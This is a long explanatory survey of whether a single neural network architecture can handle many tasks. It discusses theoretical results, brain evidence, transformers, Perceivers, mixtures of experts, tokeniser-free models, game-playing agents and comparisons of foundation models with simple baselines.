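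Solomonoff induction therefore shows that learning across all patterned tasks makes sense as a goal, but it doesn't show whether a usable architecture comes close to that goal. Ebtekar and colleagues see some signs that current networks do, and they ask researchers to investigate how much of Solomonoff induction's bias a network has before training. They also remark that even Plato might have discovered the transformer with unlimited computing power to search for good predictors, which illustrates how little possibility in principle tells us about how long a discovery will take.

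### What a network could represent, and what training finds

People also defend a general architecture by pointing to how much a network can express. The universal approximation theorems, which date from around 1990, show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as you like, if the layer is wide enough. Ebtekar and colleagues call this a misleading explanation of neural networks' success, because histograms have an equivalent property. A histogram divides the space of inputs into boxes and stores one answer in each. With twenty inputs and ten intervals for each, it would need 10²⁰ boxes and at least one example for every box. The theorems do not set a practical limit on how wide the network must be or show how training could find the weights.

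Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a photo collection with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on new pictures, since there was no pattern to learn. With the real labels, the same networks did well on new pictures. The networks could fit anything in both cases, so that ability can't explain why they did better with the real labels.

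There are stronger results for transformers. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. In *Attention is Turing-Complete* (2021), Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved that transformers are Turing-complete if the numbers inside the network have unlimited precision and the network can produce as many intermediate steps as the computation needs. Li and Wang removed the need for unlimited precision in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, but their result requires a context window (the stretch of tokens the network can attend to at once) long enough to hold the computation's working memory. Any actual transformer has a finite window, so, as Goldblum and colleagues note, it isn't Turing-complete even if it writes out its reasoning.

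That objection would apply equally to a laptop, whose memory is also finite. A more serious problem is that the weights in these proofs are chosen by hand to make the network imitate a given machine. Gradient descent would have to find such weights from examples, and that can take far more data than anyone has, as the moving-cat problem suggests.

Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021), in *One Network Fits All?*, proved something about training itself. They asked whether unrelated tasks must get in one another's way when a single network learns all of them. Each input x comes with a code c that identifies the task, and the network must learn the combined function

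g(c, x) = I₁(c) f₁(x) + I₂(c) f₂(x) + … + I_k(c) f_k(x)

where f₁ is the right answer for the first task, I₁ is 1 when the code belongs to that task and 0 otherwise, and so on for all k tasks. If the codes lie well apart and the individual tasks are smooth enough, a wide network with one hidden layer learns the whole function by ordinary gradient descent from random weights. Nobody has to divide up the data or design a part for each task. The data required is the sum of what the tasks need separately, times a factor that grows polynomially with the number of tasks and the accuracy demanded.

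The amount of data needed depends heavily on how the code identifies the task. If the network has to work out the task by following a chain of h yes-or-no choices read from a code of d digits, the data needed grows roughly as d^h. Agarwala and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable in their setting. With ten choices, which can distinguish 1,024 tasks, and a code of twenty digits, d^h is about ten trillion.

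In the most ambitious version, the code could be any program, and the network would have to learn to run it. Agarwala and colleagues cite older results from cryptography which imply that no method can learn this efficiently in general, because such a method could crack ciphers that cryptographers believe to be secure. Their theorem still shows that combining many unrelated tasks does not in itself make learning hopeless. It covers very wide, shallow networks and does not address whether training on one task helps with another.

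### The argument from the brain

The human brain seems to be an example of a general learner, and an example persuades more people than proofs about idealised learners. People learn to read, drive, cook and do algebra with the same brain design. Proponents of a general architecture also argue that one circuit repeats throughout the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, where much of this learning takes place. If so, a single design is enough to learn many kinds of task, and engineers need only find it.

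The claim about a repeated circuit goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In a 1978 essay, *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function*, he observed that the cortex has much the same layered structure almost everywhere and proposed that it consists of many copies of one basic unit, a narrow vertical column of cells. In his view, all areas perform essentially the same operation, and one handles vision and another hearing because they receive different inputs and send their outputs to different places.

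If Mountcastle was right, an area of the brain that normally processes sound should be able to process visual signals if they reach it. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000). They operated on newborn ferrets so that, in one half of the brain, nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Earlier work had shown that cells in auditory cortex rewired this way responded to light and formed a map of the visual field.

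In the new experiment, ferrets learned to go to one place for a reward when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. During training, the lights appeared where the ferrets could see them with the normal half of the brain. The researchers then showed lights in a region that only the rewired pathway covered, and the ferrets responded as they had to the earlier lights, not as they had to sound. They could also tell apart stripes of different widths, but could not make out stripes as fine as the normal visual pathway can resolve.

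This is good evidence that inputs shape much of what a cortical area does, but weaker evidence for a universal circuit. Detecting lights and telling stripes apart are much simpler than recognising a face, and the loss of sharpness suggests that the auditory cortex, or the route to it, was not fully suited to vision. Sight and hearing are also both senses, so the ferret experiments don't show whether a patch of sensory cortex could take over planning or language.

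In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean directly disputed the idea of one circuit. They proposed that the cortex uses a range of elementary operations, somewhat like the basic instructions of a computer chip, and that different areas combine them in different ways. Anatomy gives this some support, since the fourth of the cortex's six layers is thick in the primary visual area and hard to find in the primary motor area.

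Their objection does not entirely defeat the argument. An architecture can contain several kinds of part, as the transformer does, so one that combined a dozen elementary circuits could still work for every task. But such a design would probably be harder to find than a single repeated unit, because researchers would need to identify all twelve circuits and work out how to combine them.

The argument also leaves out everything below the cortex. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, holds about four fifths of the brain's nerve cells. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can no longer form lasting memories of new events, even with most of their cortex intact. *Building Artificial Neural Circuits for Domain-General Cognition* (Achterberg, Assem and colleagues, 2023) describes the brain as a set of semi-specialised regions and a core network that becomes active during complex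 tasks of any kind. The core gathers information from the specialised regions and sends back signals that steer them. On this account, the brain's generality depends on how different parts work together, so some researchers want to add brain-like features to artificial networks.

Agarwala and colleagues think such specialisation doesn't mean that one uniform network could not learn everything. If brains learn in a way that resembles gradient descent, their theorem implies that interference between tasks is not enough to explain why brains have separate regions. Limits on wiring are another possible reason. Achterberg and colleagues note that long-distance connections use a lot of energy and that it isn't feasible for every region to communicate equally with every other. An artificial network on a computer chip has different physical constraints.

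The weakest premise is that the brain learns its skills from nothing. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain that human infants are born with, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. Evolution supplied much of the bias that a learner needs under the no-free-lunch theorem, and childhood supplies the training data. The brain proves that a physical system can learn a very wide range of tasks, but because it is the product of an enormous search, we can infer little from its existence about how quickly people could carry out a similar one.

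The inherited plan may be compact, however. The human genome holds about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify each of the brain's many trillions of connections. Much of the wiring must come from general rules of growth and from experience. The design of a general learner could therefore plausibly fit in a modest amount of code, but it could still be hard to find. Goldblum and colleagues mention a computer vision model, close to the best of its time, whose code fits into 280 characters using a standard software library. It appeared in 2022, after researchers had been designing image networks for decades.

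## How one network takes in text, images, sound and actions

A transformer accepts only sequences of vectors, which are lists of numbers of a fixed length. To use one network for text, images, sound and actions, engineers have to convert each of them into such a sequence, then convert the network's final vectors back into words, images, sounds or actions. The layers in between can be the same for all four.

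### From raw data to an answer

The first step is to cut the data into tokens. For text, the standard method is byte-pair encoding (BPE). A program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text, makes that pair a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes BPE's dominance partly to fast software and to the influence of early open models.

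In the Vision Transformer, an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives

N = HW / P²

tokens. With H = W = 224 and P = 16, N is 196, and each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue). For sound, engineers cut the waveform into short segments or first convert it into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. For actions, Gato's designers wrote each robot movement as a whole number from a fixed range.

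Next, each token becomes a vector. The network looks up a text token's vector in a learned table, and computes a patch's vector by multiplying the patch's numbers by a learned matrix. The third step adds a vector that encodes the token's position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, made these position vectors from sine and cosine waves of many wavelengths, and got nearly identical results when the network learned them instead.

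An attention layer then multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much each token draws from each of the others, and the values are the information that passes between them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. The layer computes each score by multiplying the matching entries of one token's query and the other's key and adding the products. d_k is the number of entries in each query and key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the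 values.

Suppose the text is "river bank", with one token per word and d_k = 4. The query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0), the key for "river" is (2, 0, 0, 1) and the key for "bank" is (1, 0, 0, 1). The scores are 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the value for "river" is (10, 0) and the value for "bank" is (0, 10), the output for "bank" is (7.3, 2.7). Most of this output comes from "river", which helps later layers distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank.

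Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani's team suspected that large scores would otherwise push softmax into a range where changing the weights barely affects the output, so gradient descent would make little progress. They also ran eight attention calculations in parallel in each layer, because a single weighted average blurs different kinds of information together.

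After attention comes a feed-forward layer, a small fully connected network that processes each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the token's vector, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights, the same for every token in the layer. In the original transformer, this step expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then reduced it back to 512. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately. The network repeats these two steps several times.

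The network produces an answer by multiplying a final vector by one more learned matrix, which gives each possible answer a score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The Vision Transformer adds an extra token to the image patches and uses that token's final vector to score types of object. A language model scores the items in its vocabulary, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Attention in a language model must not use later tokens, so the model sets their attention scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

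### The cost of comparing every pair

Attention scores every pair of tokens, so n tokens require n² comparisons, and doubling the length of the input quadruples the work. This matters little for a sentence. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that attention takes less computation than recurrence when the sequence has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. Pictures and sound form much longer sequences, so the growth in work matters more for them.

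| Input | Tokens | Comparisons in one attention calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Image of 224 by 224 pixels, one token per pixel | 50,176 | about 2.5 billion |
| The same image in patches of 16 by 16 | 196 | 38,416 |
| Image of 512 by 512 pixels in patches of 16 by 16 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 1.28 seconds of sound, one token per sample | 61,440 | about 3.8 billion |
| The same sound in segments of 128 samples | 480 | 230,400 |

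Patches reduce the image calculation by a factor of 65,536, but a person has to choose their size, and the data must lie on a grid. A car's laser scanner, for example, produces points scattered in space, with no rows or columns to divide into patches.

### The Perceiver

In *Perceiver*, Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) proposed a different way to reduce the computation. Their network has a small set of learned vectors, called latents, which gather information from the input by cross-attention, where the queries come from the latents and the keys and values come from the input. With 512 latents and 50,176 pixels, this takes about 25.7 million comparisons, about a hundredth as many as full attention. The latents then exchange information among themselves, which takes 262,144 comparisons per layer regardless of the input's size. For M inputs, N latents and L layers of latents,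 the number of comparisons grows as MN + LN².

A single pass over the pixels could miss details, so the best version for images read them eight times and had 48 latent layers. It made about 218 million comparisons, whereas 48 layers of full attention would have needed about 121 billion.

| Data | Perceiver | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet, accuracy) | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Sound (AudioSet, average precision) | 38.4 | 43.1 |
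| Video without sound (AudioSet) | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| Video with sound (AudioSet) | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| Clouds of 3D points (ModelNet40, accuracy) | 85.7 | 91.9 |

The specialists are the best the team cited for each test. Some used extra techniques, such as balancing and blending the training examples for the sound specialist, which scored 37.5 without those steps. On ImageNet, the Perceiver also matched the standard ResNet and the Vision Transformer, which scored 77.6 and 77.9. Still, it fell more than a few per cent short of a specialist on several of these tests.

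Another experiment tested whether the network depended on the grid of an image. The researchers tagged each pixel with its coordinates, then shuffled the pixels in the same way for every picture. The Perceiver still scored 78.0. A ResNet with the same tags fell from 73.5 to 39.4, and a Vision Transformer from 76.7 to 61.7. However, the tags contained the layout. When the Perceiver learned its own tags, it scored 70.9. That version also took in the pixels only once, because training was unstable with eight passes.

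Jaegle and colleagues acknowledged that they still used position encodings and data augmentation suited to each modality. They also changed some settings between tasks, including the number of passes over the input, so the Perceiver does not meet the strict standard for a shared design.

The first Perceiver could produce only simple outputs, such as a category. *Perceiver IO* (Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit by adding output queries. Each query specifies one piece of output, such as the movement of the pixel at given coordinates, and the model computes that piece from the latents by cross-attention. It can produce 50,000 outputs from 50,000 queries, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of queries.

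Perceiver IO read raw bytes of text and averaged 81.0 on GLUE, a set of language tests. BERT, a standard transformer that used a tokeniser, averaged 81.1, and a version of BERT that read bytes and used a similar amount of computation scored 71.5. Perceiver IO was also tested on optical flow, the task of working out how far each pixel moves between two video frames. It beat the specialist RAFT on the harder version of one benchmark, with an average error of 2.42 pixels against 2.57, but did worse on another benchmark, with 4.98 against 4.23. When Perceiver IO replaced one of the transformers inside AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, the win rate stayed at 87 per cent and that component used about 3.5 times less computation.

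Sharing latents between modalities meant that someone had to choose how much weight to give each output in training. One network had to reconstruct a video's picture and sound and also name the activity shown. When training emphasised picture and sound, the network named the activity correctly 10 per cent of the time. Putting more weight on the label raised this to 45 per cent but made the reconstructed video worse.

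The Perceiver did not replace the transformer, but *AdaPerceiver* (2025) lists several descendants, including one that restored locality to save computation. The Perceiver was designed to make specialised encoders unnecessary, but it is now often used to connect them to other networks. In Flamingo, a vision-and-language model of 2022, a separate image encoder processes the picture, and a small Perceiver condenses the result into a fixed number of tokens for a language model, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes an image generator that uses the same method to reduce 1,024 patch vectors to 32. According to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL instead connect their image encoders to the language model with a simple two-layer network. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, still recommends Perceiver-style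 compression for high-resolution images.

### Mixture of experts

Text and pictures may need different processing even after both have become vectors. A mixture of experts allows this. Its sub-networks, or experts, take the place of a feed-forward layer, and a router chooses among them for each token. In the usual version, the router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the highest few, and applies softmax to those. The output is

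y = the sum of g_i(x) E_i(x) over the chosen experts

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its softmax weight. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps two. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, as in the "river bank" example. The other two experts do no work on this token, so a network can have many more weights without using much more computation per token.

Gradient descent trains the router and the experts together, so nobody has to specify which expert suits which token. It tends to raise an expert's score when more of that expert's output would lower the loss. But an expert that receives more tokens improves faster, which can lead it to receive still more. Designers therefore usually penalise uneven use or lower the scores of overused experts.

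In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing the work in a network trained from scratch on text, images and video. When they assigned text and images to separate feed-forward layers by hand, the network did better on both than with a single shared layer. When they used a mixture of experts instead, the experts specialised by modality during training. This suggests that training can produce at least some of the divisions that people would otherwise build in.

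### What people still design for each modality

Other parts of that network still handled text and images differently. Tong and colleagues took their text tokeniser from an existing language model. A separately trained encoder, whose weights stayed fixed, converted the pictures, and a separately trained decoder turned the results back into pixels. Text tokens could draw only on earlier tokens, while patches from the same picture could all draw on one another. For navigation, the researchers wrote the actions as text.

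The losses for text and images also differed. For text, the network predicted the next token. For images, it used flow matching, in which a program mixes a picture with random noise and the network learns which way to change the mixture to get closer to the picture. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and makes 25 such changes. The team gave the image loss three times the weight of the text loss.

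Designers of other models face similar decisions. *ViPER* (2025) mentions that Qwen2-VL encodes position in one dimension for text, two for images and three for video. Munikoti and colleagues describe systems that use separate generators for output, such as Stable Diffusion for images and AudioLDM for sound.

| Data | Choices when cutting it into tokens | Position | Choices when producing output |
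|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Tokeniser and vocabulary size | Place in the sequence | Usually the same vocabulary as the input |
| Images and video | Patch size, resolution, frame rate, often a pretrained encoder | Two coordinates, or three for video | Often a separate loss, decoder or generator |
| Sound | Segment length or spectrogram settings | Time, and pitch for a spectrogram | Often a separate generator |
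| Actions | Range and fineness of the numbers, or the wording | Time step | How to turn tokens back into movements |

### Removing the tokeniser

Computers store text as bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, so a network that reads bytes needs no tokeniser and a vocabulary of only 256 values. But a typical text token covers about four bytes, so the sequence becomes about four times as long and full attention needs about 16 times as many comparisons.

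MEGABYTE (2023) reduces this computation by grouping bytes into patches. A large network processes the patches and a small one fills in the individual bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer (2024) also uses patches but varies their size, using a small model's uncertainty about the next byte to decide where each patch ends. In tests with up to 8 billion weights, it matched models with tokenisers for the same amount of computation.

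Smaller tests have been less favourable to byte patches. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) compares two networks of about 350 million weights, one using four-byte patches and the other a tokeniser, trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. Its measure of loss is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. The tokeniser model's loss was 4.9 per cent lower on ordinary text and 9.3 per cent lower on computer code. It also recalled more facts, while the byte model was better at manipulating characters, scoring 53.7 per cent against 40.0. This was a single pair of training runs at one size, and the gap was shrinking as training went on. The result also depended heavily on the scoring method, and the byte model appeared to win when the researchers scored the tokeniser model on stretches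 of code longer than it had trained on.

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler design without built-in patches. Three quarters of their network's attention layers were a kind that needs less computation and has a fixed-size memory. The byte models had a lower loss than tokeniser models with the same number of weights, but always had a higher loss when both used the same amount of computation. Much of the advantage at equal weights came from the byte models' extra computation, since a tokeniser model that ran each input through its layers four times closed most of the gap. On a test of manipulating the letters in words, though, the byte model with 3 billion weights scored 99.9 per cent, against 80.8 per cent for the corresponding tokeniser model.

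The byte network also developed something like a tokeniser. When it copied a string of words with the spaces removed, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of words. Without retraining the network, the researchers made 7 of its 28 layers work on averages of about four bytes at a time, and its performance stayed close to the original. The same change made the tokeniser model perform much worse.

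The network still relied on human design choices. Wang and colleagues grouped the bytes in fours for the first 30 per cent of training, and they gave the network learned vectors for short strings of bytes. The choice of text encoding also affects how much processing a text requires. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three.

### Removing the image encoder

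*Tuna-2* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for images. It takes a Meta model that both answers questions about images and generates them, and replaces the pretrained image encoder with a simple patch layer. On twelve tests of image understanding, the new model beat an otherwise similar model with an encoder on nine, tied on one and lost on two by less than half a point. The new model learned from 550 million image-text pairs. The version with the encoder learned faster early in training, which fits the earlier finding that data can replace a built-in bias.

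Tong's team got less encouraging results with raw pixels. Their network generated worse images than it did with the best encoders, though the gap was smaller when it answered questions about pictures. One difference is that Tuna-2 started from a trained language model, while Tong's network started from random weights.

Tuna-2 also keeps 16-pixel patches, a text tokeniser and a separate component for generating images. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes a model that also lacks a pretrained encoder and uses different losses for words and pixels. *PixelUMM* (2026) extends the approach to video, but cuts the video into blocks of space and time that people specified.

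This work is therefore moving toward models with no hand-built parts, but every model described here still has some. The most progress has been on input, where a one-step conversion can now compete with a large pretrained encoder, at least for images. Output has changed less, and these pixel models provide no evidence about sound or robot movement. Someone adding radar to Tuna-2 could probably keep most of its layers, but would still have to decide how to divide the signal, mark positions and score the output.

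## One design trained afresh for each kind of task

Sharing only a design across tasks is the least demanding kind of generality, because each task has its own weights and learning one cannot interfere with another. Researchers have tested this longest in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, because they can easily add another game or simulated robot.

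### Games and simulated robots

DQN, a DeepMind program, learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used one convolutional network, one algorithm and one set of hyperparameters for every game, and trained a fresh copy on each for the equivalent of 38 days of play. Only the output layer changed, because the games allow between 4 and 18 actions. DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the games, and on 29 it reached more than three quarters of a professional games tester's score. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

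The games differ less than one might expect from their number, since they all use the same screen and joystick. The team had also picked the hyperparameters by trying them on five of the games, and DQN later did badly on the benchmark that bans tuning for each task. A good move earns one point in some games and hundreds in others, so DQN counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This kept training stable but removed the difference between large and small rewards.

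AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, played games that already had very strong specialist programs. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained the same convolutional network design separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Go suits convolution because neighbouring stones matter most and a pattern works the same way anywhere on the board. Chess suits it less, since a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its row.

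For each position, the network returns p, a probability for every move, and v, a prediction of the result. A search uses both to look ahead and produces better move probabilities, π. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second pulls the network's move choices towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular game.

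The researchers still had to describe each game to the network. They encoded a Go position as 17 grids of numbers and a shogi position as 362, and the network chose among 362 possible moves in Go and 11,259 in shogi. They also supplied the rules and a maximum game length, and scaled the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves. However, when they replaced their grid of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the result was almost identical.

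In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that a fixed minute per move and too little memory had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind's fuller report in *Science* in 2018 included a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

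The result in Go is better evidence of how much a program loses by being general. AlphaGo Zero, the specialist, used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. AlphaZero didn't, because chess and shogi lack this symmetry, yet it won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. But AlphaZero is general only across two-player board games with known rules, and generating its practice games took 5,000 of Google's AI chips.

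DreamerV3 covers a much wider range. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it with one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft. One network learns to predict what will follow each action, a second estimates how good the predicted outcomes are, and a third chooses actions. The last two learn from the first network's predictions rather than directly from the tasks.

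Sensor readings and rewards differ enormously in size among these tasks. DQN had dealt with this by ignoring the size of rewards, whereas DreamerV3 uses a scale that compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9, so the network can tell them apart without the larger one dominating training. The team used several such fixes and tested the design with each one removed in turn. Each was critical for some tasks and often made no difference to others. The design was therefore general partly because it combined fixes for particular difficulties.

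DreamerV3 matched or beat the specialists on most of the benchmarks. In the 3D mazes, it did better than agents with ten times as much experience. One exception was a version of Atari limited to two hours of play, where a specialist called EfficientZero kept the best score. EfficientZero also restarted levels early, which makes the comparison difficult. In Minecraft, after the team sped up block-breaking, every training run found diamonds without human examples. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that the agent solves this task only occasionally, and suggests that its long-term memory may be too weak.

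DreamerV3 did change in a few ways between tasks. It reads images with convolution and lists of numbers with fully connected layers. The researchers also chose how often training reused the same experience for each benchmark, and ran between 1 and 64 copies of the environment at a time. So it is not quite a shared design with nothing retuned, but it comes closer than any other system described so far. Its memory is a recurrent network, so this evidence doesn't depend on the transformer.

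### The transformer beyond translation

The transformer was first built for translation. On English to German, Vaswani and colleagues reported a score of 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.4. The Vision Transformer later showed that the design also worked on images, given enough of them to train on.

Speech recognition went through a similar change. *Conformer* (Gulati, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared networks on the harder part of a standard collection of audiobook recordings. Without a separate language model, a convolutional network got 4.6 per cent of words wrong and a transformer 5.6 per cent. The paper's own network, which puts convolution inside each transformer block, got 4.3 per cent wrong. Two years later, OpenAI trained Whisper, a nearly plain transformer, on 680,000 hours of recordings,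 compared with under 1,000 for Conformer. Whisper kept convolution only in two layers at the input, which still took spectrograms rather than raw sound.

Protein research still used much more specialised designs. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind test in 2020, its median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

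AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, but it also has parts designed specifically for proteins. The network takes the sequences of related proteins as input, because two positions that tend to mutate together are probably close in the folded shape. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates each entry using other pairs that form a triangle with it, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. A final module places the amino acids in space in a way that doesn't depend on how the protein is rotated. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped this built-in symmetry and learned it from randomly rotated examples instead, but kept the triangle updates.

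In weather forecasting, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Pangu-Weather from a transformer whose position markers depend on latitude and height. In five-day forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up, Pangu-Weather had an error of 296.7, compared with 333.7 for the European weather centre's physics-based forecast. The transformer was not essential, since DeepMind's GraphCast, a graph neural network published the same year, also beat the European centre's forecast on most measures.

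These fields mainly share the attention layer and the way of stacking it. Their complete architectures differ in ways that experts in each field chose. Adapting the shared parts still takes much less work than designing a network from nothing, but the fields do not share a single design in the strict sense.

### One architecture for every forecast?

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as hourly electricity demand or daily share prices. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a single architecture for all time series will always perform worse than specialized ones, and that researchers should stop looking for it. Time series seem like an easy case for a single architecture because they all have the same form.

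Their first reason is that a series of numbers doesn't include the factors that drive it. A weather forecaster also needs the terrain and the surrounding pressure, while a trader needs the news and pending orders. An architecture that has to handle both usually takes in only the series itself.

The other reason is a shortage of data. In one large benchmark collection, traffic and electricity each have nearly 200,000 time points, but four of the ten fields, including stocks and health, have no more than 2,500. Measuring more often doesn't solve this, according to Ma and colleagues, because the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of time the record covers. Halving the error would take a record four times as long, so a hospital that introduced a treatment ten years ago would have to wait another thirty years.

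They also looked at which models win competitions. A mixture of decision trees, a recurrent network and transformers, with hand-made input features, won a share-price competition with 3,225 teams. A plain network combined with decision trees won another, with 4,085 teams. None of the winners they examined appeared to use the architectures that researchers had designed for time series in general. Those architectures are also hard to rank. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which nearly any of eight such networks could come first on average, depending on which experimental settings were chosen.

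Ma and colleagues respond to three opposing views. The most important is that a large enough network with enough data would learn by itself to switch between the rules of different fields. They reply that text can be gathered in parallel from the whole internet, but a longer history accumulates only as time passes. The second view is that a general network saves human effort even if it is not the best. They accept this for a rough first forecast, but think a program that picks a suitable specialist model would save as much effort and forecast better. The third view is that the best average performance across many fields is a worthwhile goal in itself. They agree that fair comparisons across fields are valuable, but say that gains in the average rarely help anyone with a real forecast to make.

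Ma and colleagues make a strong case against networks that receive only a list of numbers, but a weaker one against a shared design that experts can supply with the right inputs. The limit on error applies to specialist models too, so it favours them only if experts know something that cannot be learned from the data. Missing context is more a problem with a network's inputs than with its design. Amazon's Chronos-2 (2025), for example, is a transformer that accepts related series, such as temperatures or planned sales promotions, alongside the one it forecasts. Several of the specialist models that Ma and colleagues hold up as examples, including Pangu-Weather, are also transformers.

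### Pretrained models against simple ones

Some researchers hoped to overcome the differences between fields with foundation models, which are trained first on a large general collection of data and then more briefly on each task. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether this had worked for genomics, satellite images and time series. For comparison, they trained simple models on each task's data alone, for over fifty tasks in all.

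For genomics and satellite images, the rivals were ordinary convolutional networks. A program chose how wide each layer's window should be and how far apart its sampling points should lie, then tuned the training settings. For time series, the rival was linear auto-regression, a method about a century old, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

x_t = b + w₁x_(t−1) + w₂x_(t−2) + … + w_p x_(t−p)

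Here x_t is the value at time t, p is the number of past steps the model uses, and b and the w's are fitted numbers. Automatic versions usually used about five past steps. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, so their model has at most 513 fitted numbers.

| Field | Measure | Best foundation model | Simple rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | Average score, higher is better | 0.725 (1.9 million weights) | 0.761 (up to 10.5 million) |
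| Satellite images | Average score, higher is better | 78.80 (337 million) | 77.85 (up to 32.4 million) |
| Time series | Average error, lower is better | 0.538 (5 million) | 0.551 (up to 513) |

The foundation models performed slightly better in two fields and worse in the third, after training on hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times more data. Xu and colleagues found that many developers of foundation models had compared them only with other foundation models. The time-series comparison covers long-horizon forecasts and leaves out a few models whose results were incomplete or hard to reproduce.

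This counts against large-scale pretraining in those fields, but it doesn't show that each task needs a human designer. The same search program handled both genomics and satellite images. When Xu and colleagues ran it repeatedly on three genomics tasks, it chose a different set of windows for each task, and similar sets each time it was run on the same task. So small changes in architecture mattered, but a program could find them. The program was not competitive on time series, where a person had to switch to another kind of model.

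Later work has narrowed the gap but not settled the question. In 2025, Chronos-2's developers reported the best results on three forecasting benchmarks. That same year, DeepMind's genomics model AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of DNA changes. But it learned directly from laboratory measurements, as Xu and colleagues' simple models did, and it combines convolution with transformer layers.

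### Tables of data

Most business and medical data comes in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact about them. For years, the best method for learning from tables was boosted decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 60. Boosting adds many small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

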